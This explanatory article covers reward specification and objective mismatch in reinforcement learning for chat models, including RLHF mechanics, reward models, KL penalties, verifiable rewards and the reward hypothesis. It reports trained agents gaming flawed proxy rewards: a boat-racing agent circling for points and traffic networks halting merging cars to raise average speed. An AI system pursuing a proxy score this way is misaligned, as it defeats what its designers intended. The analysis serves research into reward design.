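# Reward specification and objective mismatch in reinforcement learning for open-ended text

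## How reinforcement learning trains a chat model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical grade called a reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In many games and control tasks, the task itself determines the reward. For example, a chess program can get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude use the same method for open-ended text generation, which includes advice, explanation, conversation and fiction. These tasks have many acceptable answers and no answer key, so someone has to construct the reward. Reward specification is the choice of the rule, model or set of criteria that assigns it. The constructed reward is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the intended objective, which is whatever the designers or users want from a response, whether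 or not anyone has written it down. Training can raise the proxy reward without improving the chat model in the way its developers hoped, a problem that researchers call objective mismatch.

A chat model starts as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of web text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three stages that turn the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of requests with good answers. They then collect human comparisons between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The last two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.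 InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, was trained with about 10,000 examples in the first stage, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 prompts in the third, by Lambert's count. Newer recipes use far more data and many more rounds, but the reinforcement learning stage still works the same way.

### One prompt through training

Suppose the prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to this prompt, each a string of tokens. Training begins by sampling from that distribution, say four poems. The reward model takes in each finished poem together with the prompt and outputs one number per poem: 2.6, 1.4, 0.8 and −0.8.

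The training algorithm then compares each score with a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on this prompt. The difference is the advantage. With the average of the four scores (1.0) as the baseline, the best poem has an advantage of +1.6 and the worst −1.8. The update to the network's weights has a simple form, which Lambert treats as the core of every algorithm in this family:

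change in weights ∝ advantage × (the direction that makes this response likelier)

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce the poem again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The updated model then samples responses to the next batch of prompts, and the loop repeats. The model's only feedback on the poem is this single number. Nobody shows it a better poem or points out which line was weak.

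In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts. At each step, they sampled one response to each of 1,024 prompts and updated the model on the results. Sixty steps took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from an extra network, the value function, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction (20% in Yin and colleagues' runs) in the direction the advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps this limit but drops the value network. It samples a group of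 responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The four poems would get advantages of about 1.31, 0.33, −0.16 and −1.47.

GRPO applies a poem's advantage to every token in it, so a weak third line in the best poem is reinforced as much as the line that made it the best. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, the advantages would have been the same if the four scores had been ten times closer together. A trivial difference between near-identical poems can therefore affect the update as much as a large one. Lambert describes this bias for mathematics problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and notes a proposal to leave the division out.

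### Why this is a one-step problem

In textbook reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation in which the next action takes place. In CartPole, a standard exercise, a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Each push affects where the pole is a moment later, so the program has to learn which early pushes help keep the pole balanced many steps later. RLHF in its usual form differs because the next prompt does not depend on the policy's response. The policy receives a prompt from a dataset, responds, and receives a score, and then the episode ends.

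This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. The learner sees a context (here the prompt), picks one action (the whole response) and receives one reward. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), which applied the idea of objective mismatch to RLHF, describes the training of chat models in these terms. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), work on machine translation from user feedback already treated a full translated sentence as a single action before chat models existed.

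A 200-token poem can be treated as one action even though the policy produces it token by token. *From r to Q* (2024) formalises the token-level view, in which the state is the text so far and each new token is an action. The next state is always the old text with the new token added, so the environment is predictable and there are no dynamics to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies this as the main attraction of the bandit view. The sequence of token choices is therefore equivalent to a single choice of a complete string. The probability of that string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it, so making a response more likely means making its tokens more likely in that context.

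The problem remains hard because each possible response is one "arm" of the bandit, and the number of arms grows exponentially with response length, as *REBEL* (2024) points out. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 different strings of 200 tokens. In RLHF, the policy samples only a tiny fraction of these and gets one reward for each, after the last token. Control problems often give a reward at every step instead, which helps the learner work out which actions mattered.

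The one-step picture does not fit a model that calls tools or browses the web, because the model's actions change its later inputs. A conversation over several turns can have the same structure. The picture is accurate for a single prompt and a single response, where no later event in the episode can correct a bad score.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Human labellers do not normally supply numbers like 2.6 or −0.8. They look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, a number r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

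P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The model thus allows for disagreement and error, because the stronger response usually wins but can still lose.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then adjust the network so that it assigns high probability to the choices that the labellers made. For each pair, training minimises the loss

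loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected response scores 1 point higher, it is 1.31. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect, so most of the learning comes from pairs that it ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Lambert explains that pairs from one prompt are so alike that shuffling them through the dataset made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged their loss.

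The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A 2.6 for a goldfish poem and a 2.6 for an explanation of income tax therefore need not mean equal quality. The standard loss also ignores the strength of a preference, so it treats a poem that a labeller finds vastly better the same as one they find slightly better. Meta added a term for preference strength when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

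The reward model predicts labellers' choices and is fitted only to the pairs they saw, so its score may not measure what people want.

### The KL penalty and what it does

If training simply pushed the average score as high as it would go, the policy would end up putting all its probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest, however strange that response might be. RLHF therefore usually adds a cost for moving away from a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The objective becomes

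maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y a response sampled from the policy π, and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets the price of each unit of movement.

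This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its sum over all responses so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives the result by rearranging the objective until only one term depends on the policy. That term is −β times the divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π = π*.

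Suppose there are three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and reward model scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the most probable response has the lowest score. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, e (about 2.72) and e² (about 7.39), which gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each product by their sum gives the new policy's probabilities. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

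| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference model to 1.35 with β = 1 and 1.76 with β = 0.5, while the divergence rises from 0 to 0.32 and then to 0.92. The second step therefore adds less reward than the first but nearly twice as much divergence. As β approaches zero, response C takes all the probability. This is the right outcome if C is the best response, but if C's score is a mistake, this is how over-optimisation starts.

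Halving β has the same effect on the optimum as doubling every reward. The scale of the scores is therefore part of the specification, and it can be quite arbitrary. When Yin and colleagues combined reward-model scores with a correctness reward of 0 or 1 in the same run, they divided the scores by 20 to bring the two closer in scale. The formula also shows that the optimum never includes a response to which the reference model gives zero probability, so this kind of reinforcement learning reweights responses the model could already write.

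In practice, training only approximates the optimum, since it uses a limited number of steps and samples. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the human comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert reports that many developers have switched off the penalty when training models to reason, and Yin and colleagues did the same by setting β to zero in all the runs that share their main recipe.

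### Other sources of the score

Instead of using a reward model, developers can score a response with a verifiable reward, which comes from checking it against a known answer, a test suite or a fixed rule. For competition mathematics, Yin and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Developers can also use a judge, a language model that receives instructions, a prompt and one or more responses, and outputs a score or a preference. Some judges also receive a rubric of written criteria.

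The rest of the training loop works the same way wherever the score comes from. If the goldfish poem were scored by how many times it contained the letter e, the loop would still sample, compare and update, and the poems would fill up with e's. A mathematics problem comes with an answer to check. For requests that have no right answer, Lambert presents preferences as the usual fallback, and sets goldfish poems by two leading models of early 2025 side by side to ask which is better. Neither PPO nor the KL penalty helps answer that, so where the score should come from remains an open question.

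## Tasks with a clear objective and tasks without one

People can choose a reward for some tasks in minutes but still disagree about others after years of work. Four factors explain most of the difference: whether the task itself defines success, whether a program can check for success with little computation, whether competent people agree on the verdict, and whether the check covers everything that matters about the result.

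The effort of grading matters because reinforcement learning needs a grade for every sample. A typical run by Yin and colleagues needed about 61,000 grades in three hours, far more than human readers could supply. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His conditions are that everyone agrees what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and solutions are easy to rank by how good they are. People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key.

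A check can agree with experts on ordinary answers and still ignore something they care about. Training can then make answers worse in that respect without lowering the reward.

### Six tasks

| Task | Does the task define success? | Is it cheap to check? | Do competent people agree? | Does the check cover what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winning at Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only winning matters |
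| Maths problem with a known answer | Yes | Yes, with an answer key | Yes | The answer, but not the working |
| Code with unit tests | Mostly | Yes, once someone has written the tests | Mostly | Only what the tests exercise |
| Medical advice | Partly | Rarely | More on facts than on trade-offs | No |
| Short poem about an optimistic goldfish | Only its length and subject | Only its length and subject | Often not | No |

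Pole balancing passes every test, but the designer still has to choose a reward. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard software version of the exercise, the program earns 1 point for every step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart reaches the edge of the track, or after 500 steps. Gymnasium also offers a version that gives 0 for each step and −1 for a failure. Both versions have the same best policy, which is to keep the pole up until the end, but they score failures differently. With the first reward, a fall at step 400 scores higher than a fall at step 10. With the second, both falls total −1 unless the designer discounts later rewards. The choice of reward can make learning easier or harder, but it does not change what counts as success.

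In Go, the rules determine who won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. Its reward was the result of each game under the rules: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This reward ignores the margin of victory, so Go programs that train on it often play slack moves when ahead and win narrowly. Those moves would matter to a teacher who wanted instructive games, but not when the objective is only to win, because a half-point win counts the same as any other.

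A competition maths problem becomes just as easy to score once somebody has the answer. The check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns 1 and a sound solution with its answer in the wrong format earns 0. The second kind of error is rare. Yin and colleagues found it in 1.8% of their base model's responses on a 500-problem test. But if the user wanted an explanation that a 14-year-old could follow, the check would not measure most of what they wanted.

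Unit tests check code against known answers, as an answer key does for maths, by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the correct one. Lambert and Calandra count feedback from running code and from unit tests among the early solutions to the reward specification problem. The tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a program can pass all of them and still be insecure or impossible for a colleague to maintain.

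Medical advice includes some claims that a doctor can look up and others that nobody can check in time to train a model. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to evaluate. Some disagreements would remain even if the facts were known. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar as the reward. Larger networks reduced this risk further but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might reasonably want the safer treatment, and one without it the cheaper treatment.

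The goldfish poem has the least clear objective of these tasks. A program can count its lines and check that it mentions a goldfish, but many different poems would pass. Lambert compares two. One is in neat rhyming couplets about a fish who finds joy in a small bowl. The other has looser rhymes and a better joke about a goldfish whose three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. The request doesn't specify whether regular verse or a clever idea matters more, so readers with different tastes may choose different poems.

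When a task has no clear objective, one option is to write a reference answer and score responses by how closely they resemble it. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on explanations and other long answers in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L is repeatable and takes little compute, but the model's average rating from GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.59 before training to 3.37 after it. When they instead used a small network trained on quality ratings as the reward, the average rose to 3.98.

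### Why text is less tied to a reward than control is

Lambert and Calandra extend the idea of objective mismatch from robotics and control to open-ended language generation, which they describe as "less specific to a notion of reward" than control. In robotics and control, a program may learn to predict its surroundings and then use the predictions to choose its actions. The predictions can become more accurate without the actions improving. Experimenters can detect this by comparing the predictions' accuracy with the task's reward, such as how long a pole stayed balanced.

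In standard reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook, the reward is a fixed part of the environment that the designer of the learning program cannot change. In RLHF, the designer builds the reward from data and has no objective score to check it against. If the reward model gives a poor answer a high score, someone has to read the answer to catch the error, and their assessment is another human judgement of the kind that produced the reward model.

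A task description in control also specifies the behaviour more precisely. Ten engineers who each wrote a reward for keeping a pole upright would probably end up with programs that behave much the same. If they each wrote a reward for explaining inflation to a teenager, one might favour brevity and another accuracy, and the resulting models would give noticeably different answers. Each engineer could still defend their reward as a fair reading of the task. Lambert makes a related distinction between the costs used in control, which are physical and measurable, and preferences, which depend on people and can change. The next section considers whether one number could represent such preferences even in principle.

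### Control rewards go wrong too

Control tasks can have less clear objectives than this contrast suggests. A well-known example is the agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game instead awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that this score would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

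DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make the final goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best. Here, circling earned more reward than finishing, so a better learning algorithm would have circled more efficiently.

Reward functions in published research on self-driving cars have flaws similar to the one in the boat race video game. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 of them in detail. For nine of these, they could estimate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total than the parked car.

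The two that passed still had a problem with risk. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better, by the reward function's measure, than staying parked. The break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed. Suppose that staying parked earns 0 and a successful trip earns 100. If a crash costs 100, driving breaks even when half of all trips end in a crash. To put the break-even point at one crash in 10,000 trips, the designer has to make a crash cost about a million. Numbers like that do not come naturally to someone who is balancing a crash penalty against a small bonus for staying in lane.

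None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road-safety standards do not apply.)

Experts also make these mistakes in toy problems where they know the true objective. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to write rewards for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. 53% of the practitioners wrote rewards for which the best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Many based the reward on how good each situation was, but the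 algorithm maximizes the total reward over time. If being hungry but not thirsty gets the same reward as being neither, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also tested what happens when stronger learners train on a flawed reward. They built nine flawed rewards across four settings: the insulin task, highway traffic, a simulated COVID epidemic and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers then trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the true reward, which they had also written down. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

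In the highway task, the true objective was mainly to keep commutes short, and one proxy rewarded high average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge cars from a side road into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars altogether. Cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those trying to join it, so the average speed rose even though the merging cars were stuck. In the epidemic task, the proxy covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed clear signs of trouble. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public might resist such a policy.

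Flawed rewards did not always cause harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points.

In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were also strongly and positively correlated. Of the cases tested, only the highway with average speed as its proxy had a negative correlation. A designer who checked a sample of ordinary behaviour would usually have judged the proxy sound. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The driving review and the practitioner study are better evidence on that, and both give cause for concern.

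So control tasks and open-ended text differ in degree. Driving has much in common with medical advice. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators among the people with a stake in it, and expect the right balance between their interests to vary from place to place. Go has an unusually clear objective, so the success of reinforcement learning there is little evidence of how easy it is to write a reward for driving.

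The remaining difference is that a mistake is much easier to prove in control tasks than in text. Nobody thinks that the boat won its race. Almost anyone would prefer a parked car to a crashed one, and this agreement is enough to show that seven published rewards were wrong. In the highway experiment, the true reward was a formula that the experimenters could plot against the proxy. For text, people agree this widely only in flagrant cases, such as when a model asked for a goldfish poem writes an essay on income tax. There is no such agreement about which of two competent goldfish poems is better, and a chat model that already writes competently spends most of its training on choices like that.

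A mistake in a reward is also easier to prove than to find. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive method for validating a reward apart from the manual checks of Knox and colleagues. It described one of these checks, looking for bad behaviour that the reward encourages, as impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

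### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Because verifiable tasks are so much easier to train on, a developer might hope that training a model on them also makes it good at conversation. Comparisons between existing models cannot show whether this works, because a model trained with verifiable rewards has usually seen different prompts as well as a different reward. To separate the effects of prompts and reward, Yin and colleagues started every main run from Qwen3-4B-Base, used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO recipe, and changed only where the prompts came from and what scored the responses.

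The prompts came from three pools. The first contained competition maths problems, and the second contained questions from the web, mostly in science and engineering, with reference answers. The third contained open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project, and only 4.4% of these concerned mathematics or statistics. For the maths and web questions, a verifier could compare the final answer with the reference. The alternative was an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored the whole response without access to a reference answer.

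Yin and colleagues then tested each model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For conversation, they used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges each response against one from an older GPT-4 model. The figures below are percentages of correct answers for the first two tests and percentages of wins for the other two. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate is corrected for length.

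| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
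| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The prompts and the reward strongly affect the chat scores but barely affect the maths scores. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were maths problems and 12.7 points when they were web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters more when prompts allow responses to differ in more than the final answer. A request for travel advice allows much more of this variation than a competition problem does.

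The study supports the contrast between the two kinds of task, because training on maths with a verifier did not make the model good at conversation. That run scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after five passes through its prompts and only 29.9 after fifteen. Over the same period, the chat run with a reward model rose from 42.4 to 61.2. More verifiable data does not seem to help much either. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3.

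Much of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 after maths training probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers. About a quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after maths training. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already a working assistant, maths training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3. Chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

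The same results suggest that a learned score is precise enough to train on. Training on one score per response, from a reward model that never saw a reference answer, improved conversation far more than training with the verifier did and nearly matched it on MATH500. MATH500 is scored against answer keys, so that result does not depend on a judge's taste. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter base model, which scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after chat training, compared with 82.4 and 35.6 after maths training with a verifier. Training with smaller reward models also worked, although it gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of only about 54.

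The maths result is weaker evidence for reward models than it first appears. Every combination in the table gained between 6 and 8.2 points on MATH500, and a separate run with only 1,000 chat prompts had already reached 76.4. Gains this similar are little help in judging which reward is better. It seems more likely that the base model already had most of the ability and that almost any sensible training would have brought it out. On harder problems from AIME, an American competition, training with the verifier scored higher, at 14.3% against 11.7% for chat training. That 2.6-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference, since two runs of one mixed recipe with different random seeds differed by 1.5 points on the same test.

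Developers can use more than one reward. Yin and colleagues trained a model on maths with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either stage alone. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was 48.8, well below the 61.2 from chat training alone.

The chat scores need more caution, since they come from a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score three of the runs again:

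| Run | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

Chat training still scored higher, by more than Gemini's margin of error of about 2 points. But the two judges disagreed widely on the percentages: one had a model beating GPT-4 Turbo in most AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, while the other had the same model losing nearly four in five. The ranking of the runs is therefore much more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

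Response length is another possible explanation. The median response on AlpacaEval was 729 tokens after chat training, compared with 434 to 440 after training with a verifier. The AlpacaEval 2 scores correct for length. For Arena-Hard, Yin and colleagues also calculated a style-controlled win rate, which adjusts for length and for formatting such as headings and bullet points. Chat training scored 77.0 on this measure and maths training with a verifier scored 62.8, which narrowed the gap from about 15 points to about 14. However, no human readers compared the responses, and all of these checks might have missed a preference that the reward model shared with both judges.

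## What a single number can express

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what he called the reward hypothesis, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton held that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, so under the hypothesis, someone could pursue any goal by being given numerical rewards along the way and trying to earn the highest possible total on average.

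Sutton's reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues made a different claim, that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. The two claims are independent, and only Sutton's matters for whether a single number can express how good an answer is.

### The conditions for the hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. Since outcomes are often uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A chat model is a lottery over responses, so preferring one chat model to another is a preference between lotteries. Four of the conditions come from the theory of choice under risk that John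 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and Bowling and colleagues added a fifth about time.

Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, one is better or the two are equally good. Suppose somebody asks a chat model whether their first novel is any good, and it could send a candid reply or a comforting one. Completeness requires the designer to prefer one reply or be indifferent between them, so the designer cannot treat them as incomparable. A small improvement to one reply distinguishes indifference from incomparability. If the designer is indifferent, correcting a typo in the candid reply makes it better than the comforting one, whereas if the replies are incomparable, the corrected reply may still be neither better nor worse.

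Transitivity requires that a designer who prefers a rhyming goldfish poem to a funny one, and the funny one to one in free verse, also prefers the rhyming poem to the free verse one. If the designer instead preferred the free verse poem to the rhyming one, the preferences would form a cycle. No three numbers could represent them, because the rhyming poem's number would have to be both higher and lower than the free verse poem's.

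Independence concerns mixtures. Writing ≽ for "is at least as good as", A ≽ B must hold exactly when

pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

for any third option C and any probability p between 0 and 1. Take two chat models that both write poem C nine times in ten. The rest of the time, one writes poem A and the other writes poem B. A designer who prefers A to B must prefer the model that sometimes writes A, since the two models differ only when the choice is between A and B.

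A limit on an average can break independence. Suppose a developer wants the most useful medical chat model that makes serious errors in at most 2% of its answers. Model A scores 4 for usefulness and errs in 1% of answers. Model B scores 8 but errs in 3%, so the developer picks A. Now suppose each model passes half its questions to a third model that always refuses, which scores 0 for usefulness and makes no errors. The mixture with A scores 2 and errs in 0.5% of answers, while the mixture with B scores 4 and errs in 1.5%. Both are within the limit, so the developer now picks the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues construct the same reversal in a small decision problem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives are hard to express as a single reward because they also impose limits, in the form of minimum criteria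 to meet. Having several drives would not in itself be an obstacle, since a fixed formula can combine them.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Let A be a brilliant poem, B an ordinary one and C working instructions for making nerve gas. If a designer would not accept any chance of the instructions, however small, in exchange for a better poem, no such gamble exists. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that an "infinitely bad" outcome like this calls for two numbers. The chance of avoiding disaster is compared first, and quality matters only when those chances are equal.

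A single reward can only give the disaster a finite penalty. If the brilliant poem scores 2, the ordinary poem 1 and the instructions −1,000,000, gambling on the brilliant poem has the same expected reward as always writing the ordinary one when the chance of producing the instructions is about one in a million. The crash penalties in self-driving research work the same way. The dictionary rule, which compares risk first and quality only to break ties, also has a drawback, because a designer who followed it strictly would give up any amount of quality for the smallest reduction in risk.

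Bowling and colleagues' condition about time is called temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same event before two possible continuations must multiply the gap in value between them by a factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that event. The gap can shrink or disappear, but it cannot reverse. A novelist breaks this condition by wanting a funny second chapter after a sad first one and a sad second chapter after a funny one.

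Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward can represent them, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest event. Without the condition about time, a reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history. The four older conditions guarantee a utility u, a number for each history whose average ranks lotteries correctly. The reward for a new event t after a history h is then the change in utility:

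r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. They define a task in three ways, the simplest being a list of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. No Markov reward can express the task of crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another example is a task with two situations that offer the same two actions, where the program must choose a different action in each.

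The second task has a simple equivalent in writing. Suppose a program writes a two-stanza poem in which exactly one stanza should rhyme, and the reward scores each stanza separately. Let R₁ and U₁ be the rewards for a rhymed and an unrhymed first stanza, and R₂ and U₂ the corresponding rewards for the second.

| Poem | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymed, unrhymed | Yes | R₁ + U₂ |
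| Unrhymed, rhymed | Yes | U₁ + R₂ |
| Rhymed, rhymed | No | R₁ + R₂ |
| Unrhymed, unrhymed | No | U₁ + U₂ |

The totals of the two acceptable poems add up to R₁ + U₁ + R₂ + U₂, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable poems. Therefore, whatever the four numbers are, the acceptable poems cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the designer makes the two acceptable poems tie for the highest total, all four poems tie.

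Such tasks appeared in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tested. They drew random lists of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions, and found that some of the lists had no Markov reward. Such lists became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

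A reward that depends on both stanzas solves the stanza problem, since it can give 1 if exactly one rhymes and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the condition about time and note that adding information to the state fixes it. A reward model in RLHF already has that information because it scores the finished response.

### Scoring a whole response once

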